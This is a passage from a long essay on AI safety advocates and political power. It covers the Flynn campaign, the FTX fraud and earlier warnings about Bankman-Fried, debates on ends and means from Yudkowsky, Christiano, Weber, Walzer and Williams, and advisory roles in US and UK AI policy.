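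A local Democratic organiser who replied to the post judged the campaign much more harshly. The organiser said voters sometimes saw three advertisements for Flynn in an hour of television and still couldn't work out what he had done or stood for. He had fewer than 10 donations from Oregonians outside his family, while Salinas had more than 750. The organiser also called the advertising against Salinas false, and thought that approaching her about pandemics would have achieved more than trying to defeat her. The supporters' calculations left out the necessary comparison between having Flynn in Congress and having Salinas there, and by their own account members of Congress weren't opposed to the pandemic plan.

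*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argues that Flynn probably could not have passed the plan even if he had won. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House, the Senate could block the bill, and only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the previous Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The author also feared that electing effective altruists would turn the movement into a faction of the Democratic Party and give its opponents a reason to attack it. The essay recommends persuading officials already in office.

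### The fraud

FTX promised to keep its customers' money safe. Judge Barrington Parker wrote in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the opinion upholding the conviction, that Bankman-Fried instead moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda and elsewhere. According to *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, FTX told customers to pay dollars into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Bankman-Fried also had a colleague change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had deposited, with a credit line of $65 billion.

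In the autumn of 2021 Bankman-Fried asked Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, what would happen if it invested another $3 billion in other companies. She warned him that if the market fell and lenders wanted their money back, Alameda could repay them only by taking billions from FTX's customers. He went ahead anyway, and over the next few months he invested customers' money, including hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. The market crashed in May and June 2022, and Alameda repaid its lenders about $6.5 billion, almost 70% of it customers' money. In November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

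Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried and his colleagues made over $100 million in political donations to both parties, all with money from Alameda that ultimately came from customers without their knowledge. To hide his part in some of the donations, he sent the money through two colleagues, who gave it in their own names and later pleaded guilty to breaking campaign finance law. The prosecutors were inconsistent about how much of the giving broke that law. In their introduction they call the whole $100 million unlawful, but in their detailed account they list more than 300 unlawful contributions worth "tens of millions of dollars". No jury decided the matter, because the Bahamas had not extradited him on the campaign finance charge.

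Prosecutors thought Bankman-Fried made the donations partly to get laws that would help FTX. One of the two colleagues, Ryan Salame, wrote privately that the giving would "weed out" politicians in both parties who opposed cryptocurrency. Flynn's supporters had complained that opponents and the local press unfairly portrayed him as serving the crypto industry. They may have been right about Flynn, but voters had good reason to wonder what his main backer wanted.

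A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to AP (2026). Bankman-Fried argued in his defence that he had expected everyone to get their money back, and some of his investments became very valuable. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that the stake in Anthropic substantially helped to repay FTX's customers. An appeals court held in June 2026 that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he could return it. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reported that he was also seeking a pardon from President Trump.

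Recipients returned very little of the political money. By March 2024, 251 candidates had returned more than $3 million, according to CoinDesk (2024). A forum user, Jason, used the prosecutors' memorandum to count about $3.45 million returned to the government and $280,000 to the bankrupt company (*Jason's Shortform*). The total is less than 4% of what prosecutors said Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues gave. Prosecutors also said that some of his charitable donations came from other people's money.

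### The earlier warnings

Some of Bankman-Fried's first colleagues had tried to remove him four years before the collapse. In April 2018, Mac Aulay and three other Alameda executives confronted him, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. In a document prepared for the meeting and later obtained by TIME, they accused him of misreporting numbers and resisting proper accounting, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to go, so the four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

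Mac Aulay and others also warned leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried, according to four people with knowledge of the conversations. Those leaders were MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund. In an email that TIME saw, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the Centre did not tell TIME why. MacAskill continued to support him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and he replied, "Very much so!"

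Many of TIME's sources are anonymous, and the main named one is a close friend of Mac Aulay, whom some leaders distrusted after disputes at the Centre. No one who gave the warnings claims to have foreseen a crime on this scale, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reports the argument that movement leaders lacked the expertise to weigh the warning signs, and that investigating them was a job for regulators, police and journalists.

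This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the leaders should have detected the fraud, but it is weaker as a defence of what they did next. Even without accounting expertise, they could see that a management team had resigned over doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty, and that this was a reason to check his books, or at least not to vouch for him.

The public has learned little about how the leaders reasoned. One person the Centre contacted told TIME that the Centre had held an internal inquiry in 2019 into its relationship with Alameda, and that MacAskill conducted part of it. In December 2022 the Centre's parent organisation, Effective Ventures, launched an independent investigation. MacAskill and Beckstead cited this investigation when they declined to answer TIME's detailed questions.

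### Depending on one donor

Bankman-Fried's wealth gave people a reason to dismiss the warnings about him. The Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, and someone who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. An early Alameda employee said that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work in it later. These are individual impressions, but the incentive they describe doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, because an organisation whose plans depend more on one person has more to lose by discovering something bad about him.

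Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* argues that effective altruism relied too heavily on heroic individuals. Strong institutions let a movement survive misjudging several people, but it has to judge character perfectly if it gives its heroes unaccountable power. The movement's leaders had let Bankman-Fried finance their work, promote their ideas and try to get one of their own into Congress, so their mistake about him damaged all three efforts.

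The case is much weaker evidence about advocates who seek power lawfully. Stealing the deposits would still have been fraud if Bankman-Fried had given all the money to hospitals. His conviction is no evidence that a donor who spends his own money on elections, or a researcher who joins a company's board, will behave as he did. A separate dispute, over whether his moral philosophy made the fraud more likely, began almost as soon as FTX failed.

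Flynn's defeat is better evidence about ordinary political spending, since his campaign would have had the same weaknesses with clean money. But it was only one race, with an inexperienced candidate. Depending on an honest donor is also risky, because he can still lose his fortune or change his mind, and the people he pays may still hesitate to criticise him. A year after the collapse, Obsolete described Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy as the biggest funder of AI safety.

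## After FTX: ends, means and dirty hands

The fraud at FTX raised the question, even for AI safety advocates who had nothing to do with it, of which acts are still wrong when human survival is at stake. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and many more if future generations count. An advocate who judges acts only by their expected results could excuse almost any lie or theft by claiming that it lowers the risk by that much.

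### Double or nothing

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise total happiness, should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society, valuing a bet only by its average payoff. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance that it all disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried wondered whether a second Earth would add as much value as the first, and how anyone could know the odds, but he accepted the pure hypothetical. Cowen suggested that he would gamble himself into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

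Each round multiplies the expected value of the stake by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so ten rounds multiply it by 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the player has to win every round to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. The expected value is above 1 only because about one player in 840 ends up with 1,024 Earths and the rest end up with nothing. Playing another round after a win always raises the expected value, so a player who maximizes it never stops and will almost certainly lose everything.

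A charity that makes hundreds of small, unrelated grants can sensibly go by averages, because its successes make up for its failures, but in Cowen's game a single loss ends everything. Anyone who thinks that losing the only Earth would far outweigh gaining another can refuse to play. Tsipursky (2022), a commentator on decision-making, thought most people would refuse even one round, and blamed FTX's fall on a willingness to take such bets. An AI company that accepted a large chance of extinction in return for a wonderful future would be making a similar bet, with everyone else's world at stake.

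A run of wins can also fool onlookers. If 840 entrepreneurs each made ten such bets, about one would survive, and he would look like a genius. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalls that the colleagues who left Alameda in 2018 had called Bankman-Fried reckless and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. They expected the firm to fail, but when it made billions, some decided they had misjudged him. One wrote after the collapse that saying anything harsher would have felt like "a tremendous failure to update".

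It is harder to say whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy led him to commit fraud. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill says he had worried that the trial would uncover a spreadsheet called something like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". He came to doubt that the fraud was carefully planned, partly because it was a bad bet even by utilitarian standards. He also cites research by Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, who found that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits and often don't see their actions as fraud. MacAskill still thinks the philosophy might have contributed indirectly. Bankman-Fried may have felt that the good he did entitled him to do some wrong, or he may have got used to ignoring what could go wrong.

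A commenter on MacAskill's reflections disagreed, arguing that a group made up mostly of effective altruists had committed the fraud partly because of consequentialist reasoning. The commenter claimed that effective altruists, about a millionth of the world's population, had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history, but FTX alone would make up 10% of a list of ten. MacAskill isn't a neutral judge, since he had brought Bankman-Fried into the movement, but the evidence fits his view fairly well. Bankman-Fried's decision to ignore Ellison's warning about Alameda's debts seems to have come more from a habit of taking huge risks than from moral reasoning.

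### Distrusting one's own reasons

People in the movement had thought about ends and means long before FTX existed. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries often sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, then become corrupt themselves without planning to. In Yudkowsky's view, evolution favoured ancestors who felt righteous while taking power and then used it for themselves. A person's feeling that it would be right to seize power is therefore poor evidence that anyone else would benefit.

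Feeling justified in cheating one's way into power could be poor evidence that one would do good with it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people are considering it and only 10 of them would do good with power. If 9 of those 10 feel justified, and so do 54 of the other 90, then 63 people feel justified but only 9 of them, or 14%, would do good. That is only slightly higher than the 10% for the whole group.

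Yudkowsky's solution was a rule that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He worded it this way because people would otherwise insist that the benefit was real in their own case. He still considered himself a consequentialist, but one who had concluded that humans get better results by following such rules. He would not have imposed the rule on an AI without the human tendency to be corrupted by power. He said that he didn't steal from banks to fund his own altruistic projects.

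The rule forbids cheating, so people can still openly run for office or accept a board seat. But Yudkowsky's reasons for the rule should also worry honest candidates. If people can't trust the feeling that they are the right person to seize power, they can't trust it much more when a company offers them a senior job.

*Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016) addresses a different weakness, that a consequentialist can be an unreliable friend. Christiano suggests choosing each act as if the choice would show everyone that he is the kind of person who does such things. Before breaking a promise, he would consider the harm if the other person had known in advance that he would break it. Usually that person would never have relied on him, and both would have been worse off.

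The test also covers wrongs that will probably stay secret. Christiano expected a betrayal with a 5% chance of discovery to damage trust about ten times as much, if discovered, as one with a 50% chance, so the average damage is roughly the same. He reasoned that people need stronger deterrents against hidden wrongs and learn more about someone's character from them. He would still probably lie if someone asked about a secret and refusing to answer would give it away. He thought this passed his test because he had told everyone he would do this.

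One reader of *Integrity for consequentialists* objected that people trust those who keep to ordinary standards of honesty, even when a clever theory recommends otherwise. Christiano answered that his principle was compatible with ordinary standards. Six years later, he was more sympathetic to moral norms that don't depend on consequences, and thought his earlier attempts to justify them by their consequences involved some "motivated cognition and philosophical error". He still endorsed integrity but was less certain about the theory behind it.

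*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a forum essay from August 2022, points out that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. If so, a consequentialist has a reason to become someone who observes side constraints, which are limits that hold whatever the results. This advice is sound but odd for a consequentialist, because it works best on people who have stopped asking whether each lie is worth telling.

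Two months before FTX failed, Karnofsky published "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". He argued that maximising one thing means giving up everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. He thought effective altruists couldn't define or measure the good well enough to be sure, but he was reassured that most of them were moderate people with ordinary values who didn't live by the theory. A community of moderate people can still depend on one extremist for its money, however, and after the collapse Karnofsky said he would write that part of the essay less reassuringly.

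In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022) wrote that if the reports of fraud were true, those responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles" of effective altruism. He said that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and that anyone who thought they were the exception was fooling themselves. He cited Karnofsky's essay, his own latest book and one by the philosopher Toby Ord as evidence that the movement had long taught this. He also admitted that he had considered worries about people misusing the movement's ideas speculative, and that he had probably been wrong. 80,000 Hours added a note to its interview with Bankman-Fried to withdraw its praise of him as an example of someone with an ambitious, high-impact career.

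MacAskill's sources show that the movement's leaders had condemned this kind of behaviour in advance. They also show that written warnings do little to restrain a rich man who thinks he knows better. Several readers instead wanted to know what MacAskill had checked before he agreed to advise the FTX Future Fund. Finding out whether a generous ally is committing fraud is much harder than refusing to commit it oneself.

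### Weber, Walzer and Williams

Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly asked which rules produce the best results for fallible people. Philosophers have also asked whether someone can do what is best overall and still do wrong.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" to students in Munich in January 1919, during the revolution that followed Germany's defeat in the First World War. He described an ethic of conviction, whose followers do what they believe is right and leave the results to God. He contrasted it with an ethic of responsibility, whose followers must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including those that depend on other people's weakness or stupidity. Weber thought politicians needed the ethic of responsibility because politics ultimately relies on force, and good ends often require morally dangerous means. He also said that no ethics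 could tell them when the end justifies the means.

Weber was moved by a mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and still, at some point, says "Here I stand, I can do no other". He did not want politicians only to calculate. He thought they had to fight vanity every day, because it tempts people to enjoy power for its own sake. He also noticed that people who preach love often end up demanding one last act of violence to end all violence.

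The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its usual name in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). He imagined a decent candidate who can win an election only by promising school building contracts to a crooked local party boss. Once in office, he must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel leader to find bombs hidden around the city. Walzer thought that ordering the torture might be the right decision and still leave the man guilty of a moral wrong. In his view, a good politician would give the order and know he was guilty, and someone who felt no guilt should not be trusted with such decisions.

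Walzer worried that the guilt of Weber's hero was too private, since nobody else could tell whether it was real. He preferred the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for a just cause and accept execution as their punishment. He conceded that politicians rarely face anything similar, because there is nobody to punish them.

In the same year the British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked utilitarianism with the story of George, a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will advance the research much faster. A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept.

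*Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, describes two connected objections that Williams made to utilitarianism. The first is that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, because their doctrine of negative responsibility blames people for acts by others that they could have prevented. The second is that thinking like a utilitarian is incompatible with integrity, by which Williams meant acting from the commitments at the centre of one's life. As a utilitarian, George would have to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans changed which choice had the best consequences.

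### Joining a company one thinks reckless

George's choice closely resembles that of an advocate offered a job at a reckless AI company, but his case for accepting is stronger than most advocates' would be. He knows who would take the job if he refused and that this man would do more harm, while advocates usually have to guess at both.

Williams's objection is strongest against an engineer who would make the models more powerful. If she believes the models may kill everyone, she would be working against her own convictions because of what another engineer might do. The objection is weaker against a safety researcher or a director, who may see the job as the best way to act on those convictions. Carlsmith and Christiano seem to be in this position. But then they need to be right that the job reduces the danger, so they still have to consider results.

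Critics of Williams reply that George is self-indulgent if he keeps his hands clean and other people die as a result. Williams answered in a later essay that acting on a conviction is different from admiring yourself for having it. That clears George of vanity, but the people whom the faster research would kill might not find it a good enough reason for his refusal.

Weber would let the advocate join, but would hold him responsible for the foreseeable consequences. If the company can be expected to use a well-known critic's name to reassure the public, as Ngo predicted after Christiano's appointment, the critic is responsible for that too and can't later excuse himself by saying that the company exploited his good intentions. Those who refuse are also responsible for their choice if they could foresee that someone worse would take the seat.

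For Walzer, guilt depends on whether taking the job wrongs anyone. Accepting a job isn't normally a moral violation, so there may be nothing to feel guilty about. But a company that endangers people without their agreement arguably wrongs them, and so does an employee who helps it. If so, the employee might be right to join and still owe those people something, such as a frank public account of the risk. Carlsmith's insistence on being able to write publicly would help him meet that obligation.

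### Softening a public statement

In 2023 Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of lying to gain influence. Leahy ran an AI company, Conjecture, and campaigned for a halt to developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The two said they kept meeting people who privately thought a halt would be best but considered it infeasible. In public, these people supported something milder and avoided saying what they really wanted, so that politicians and companies would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, and that it harms other advocates by making those who openly call for a halt look like a tiny minority.

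One reader objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. For example, a campaigner who prefers a $20 minimum wage can argue for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another reader thought that no social movement would have achieved much without this kind of compromise. A third asked whether staff at the companies and grant-makers really wanted a halt, since they might not have called for one simply because they didn't want it.

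The minimum wage comparison works as long as the campaigner admits to preferring $20 when asked. Another comment described a harder case. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to its effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission. The answer was evasive, although the senators had just heard Blumenthal quote Altman's stronger statement.

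Understating one's fears to officials fairly clearly fails Christiano's test. If officials know that advocates do this, they will adjust every estimate upward, so the understatement will stop working and they will misunderstand advocates who say exactly what they think. An advocate passes the test by telling an official, "I would prefer a halt, but I am here to argue for better testing". Christiano did something similar when he published his estimate of the risk while joining OpenAI's board.

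Weber was more willing to hold back the truth. After the war, some Germans wanted to publish every document that showed their country's guilt, because they believed truthfulness was an absolute duty. Weber argued that enemies would abuse the documents and inflame passions, and that only an impartial investigation would establish the truth. The effective altruists faced a similar choice after FTX. MacAskill stayed silent for more than a year on the advice of lawyers and outside investigators, who thought his statements might influence other witnesses. One commenter defended his silence by saying that people must sometimes sacrifice "our own natural desire to do what feels right". Others answered that the more the movement claimed innocence without evidence, the guiltier it would look.

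Both sides in that exchange were arguing about consequences. Williams would also have asked how staying silent affected the person who did it. Someone who took up AI safety to warn the public, and then weakens the warning to protect her access, may be giving up what she wanted access for.

### Misleading a regulator

The most sympathetic reason to mislead a regulator would be to stop a disaster. A safety tester might be convinced that a new model is extremely dangerous even though the tests are inconclusive. He could then report a failure that never happened, leading the regulator to block the release.

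A simple calculation might favour the lie, especially if the tester thinks the alternative is extinction. Yudkowsky's rule forbids it, because the tester is cheating to take control of someone else's decision, and he shouldn't trust his certainty that he knows better. Under Christiano's test, the tester must imagine a regulator who knows that advocates invent results. That regulator would ignore even their true results, and might then fail to stop the next dangerous model.

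Weber would count that damage among the foreseeable results, but he offered no formula that rules out every exception. Williams did not defend an absolute prohibition either. If a captain will kill twenty captives unless an explorer shoots one of them, Williams thought the explorer should probably shoot. But he rejected negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they cause. On his view, if the tester reports the inconclusive results truthfully and the company releases the model anyway, the company is to blame for the harm. A strict utilitarian would also blame the tester if lying would have prevented it.

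Walzer's account fits this case best, because the tester has plainly wronged the regulator and the public it acts for. If the lie was justified at all, the tester should admit it and accept the punishment. Unlike Walzer's politicians, he could be punished, because knowingly lying to the federal government about something that matters to its decision is a crime in the United States. But an immediate confession would let the regulator reverse its decision, so he has a reason to put off confessing for as long as he thinks the danger remains, perhaps forever.

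Yudkowsky and Christiano would therefore treat the ban on such lies as almost absolute, even though they justified it by its results. They doubted that anyone could recognise an exceptional case while in it. Walzer thought that such cases did occur and that a good leader had to be able to act in them. When extinction is at stake, every case can look exceptional, which is a good reason for advocates to prefer the stricter view.

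### Guilt as an excuse

Many philosophers think dirty hands is a confused idea. If ordering the torture is the right thing to do, all things considered, then it isn't wrong, and the politician has nothing to feel guilty about. He may feel terrible, and that may even be useful, because it makes leaders hesitate next time, but it doesn't show that he did anything wrong.

One reply draws on everyday promises. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but still owes the friend an apology and an explanation, because the stranger's stronger claim didn't cancel the friend's. Similarly, a person whom the state tortures to save a city has a complaint against whoever gave the order. Critics can accept all of this and call it a regrettable harm instead of a wrong. The disagreement is then partly about words, but the choice of words affects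 what people do next. Those who think they caused only a regrettable harm may consider the matter closed, when they would still have to answer to someone they had wronged.

The practical objection is more worrying for advocates. A person who believes that serious leaders must sometimes get their hands dirty may start to treat guilt as a sign of seriousness. He can deceive people and think better of himself for feeling guilty about it. Walzer saw this danger in Weber's suffering hero, which is why he wanted other people to judge and punish the wrong. Private guilt does the wrongdoer little harm and gives the people he deceived no way to object. Advocates later proposed rules for themselves that were meant to provide some outside check.

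Walzer was also writing about politicians, who claim to act for the public and whom voters can remove. A researcher, donor or company director who deceives the public to save it has no such mandate. Someone can accept that a president may occasionally have to do wrong for the country and still deny that a private person may decide on his own authority to do wrong for humanity.

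## 2023 to 2025: advisers in Washington and London, and the reaction

Elected governments can claim a mandate that a private person lacks, and in 2023 many of them wanted help from people who understood AI. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and few ministers or members of Congress had staff who could explain it. AI safety advocates had studied AI for years, and their main funder was willing to pay for them to work in government.

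### Fellows in Congress

In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He recalls in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that people who knew AI well had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He set up a fellowship to train them. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its first class. It then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

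Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, find a government office or think tank that will take them, and work there for a year or two. Most earn $105,000 a year, much less than an AI company would pay. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to pay the salary of someone who works in Congress or a federal agency, so a senator can get an expert without spending the office's budget.

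In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of these placements. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports its main claims. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer led the Senate's inquiry into regulating AI, and the three senators who served as his lieutenants each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would draw Congress's attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately.

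Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that nine fellows worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder.

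Horizon could keep all its promises and still serve the purposes of its funder, Open Philanthropy, because paying for AI experts already meant that Congress would spend more time on AI, without anyone telling the fellows what to think. Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a law. The most suggestive case is Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped.

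Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy described the fellowship and many of its grants on its website. But a voter or lobbyist who met a fellow in a senator's office probably would not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

### RAND and Biden's order

Jason Matheny connected several of these organisations. He founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became head of RAND, a large think tank that advises the government on security. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at his discretion. In 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

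While Matheny was in the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip limits. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

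Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for that section. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the claim in a letter to Matheny and demanded details (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND had said it made only initial recommendations for some provisions. It later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though its researchers had contributed technical expertise.

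RAND could have had considerable influence even if these statements are true. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed a key executive action due the following week. Even if Matheny wrote none of the order himself, others at RAND, which he led, could have written some of it.

Cruz also noted that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This is weak evidence of who thought of them, because the testimony came only six weeks before the order, when officials were presumably already drafting it, and the leading AI companies had promised the White House in July to let outsiders test their models. RAND's drafts, if Politico described them correctly, are better evidence, and suggest that advocates shaped the wording of the reporting rules and may have been the reason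 some of the rules were included.

But the order did not let officials stop a release, so a company could report that its model looked dangerous and release it anyway. Two RAND researchers also warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

### Downing Street and Bletchley

British advisers had a shorter route to power because they only had to convince the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's testing institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the companies' leaders well, helped design a government taskforce that spring.

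Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June and found only one researcher in the department who specialised in frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had over 50 years of combined experience. Christiano joined its advisory board, alongside the director of Britain's signals intelligence agency and a deputy national security adviser. Its partners included RAND and ARC Evals, a nonprofit from Christiano's own research centre that tested models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce aimed to stop AI companies "marking their own homework".

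*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023) reported that people assessing AI companies' work for the government had ties to those companies or to effective altruist funders. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's firm, and the government did not say whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. David Krueger, a researcher advising the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders. Clifford's connection is the most troubling, since he was helping to decide how the government would deal with one of his investors. But Byline Times found no decision that any of these ties had changed, and in 2023 it would have been hard to find frontier AI experts who had never been paid by the companies or by effective altruists.

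Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. US vice president Kamala Harris and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen attended. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that Sunak could fairly claim some successes. That week Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute. The British institute would test models before and after release for harms ranging from bias to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

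Leicht credits these achievements to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. This seems mostly right, because within months a handful of advisers got the government to set up a laboratory to work on a fairly obscure worry. But company leaders also had Sunak's attention, and he had his own reasons to host a summit that made Britain look important.

In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute, and he left Anthropic's trust to take the job. As an advocate, he had spent years designing tests for dangerous models. He would now run them for the government, though the companies still decided what to release.

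### New names

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later the successor to the Bletchley summit met in Paris as the "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told attendees, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". Whittlestone cites the remark in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* to show how quickly politicians had lost interest. Within days Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

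The British institute also stopped working on bias. Many critics of the advocates had wanted governments to worry more about bias and less about extinction, so the change left the advocates' own concerns largely intact.

Both institutes survived into late 2026, though neither still had "safety" in its name. The Star reported in May that Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The AI Security Institute lists her as vice-chair and another former prime ministerial adviser, Henry de Zoete, as director. In Washington, Christiano was still a senior adviser to the renamed center when he joined OpenAI's board in September. The advocates had kept much of their access, but they hadn't obtained anything like the approval system for medicines. The Star noted that governments had largely not created one for AI.

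### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance through rules that only rich firms can afford to follow. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that companies were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. According to TechRepublic, Sacks had already taken Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that it would oppose his agenda. Amodei said Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with being "woke" or anti-woke.

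Sacks wasn't the first to make this accusation. After the Bletchley summit, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* suggested that talk of catastrophe could, at its most cynical, help powerful companies protect their markets and capture regulation.

The usual reply is that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". People were worrying about superintelligence years before they had an AI company to protect, which supports his view. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks this makes the company hypocritical, because it builds what it fears and makes it seem acceptable for others to do the same.

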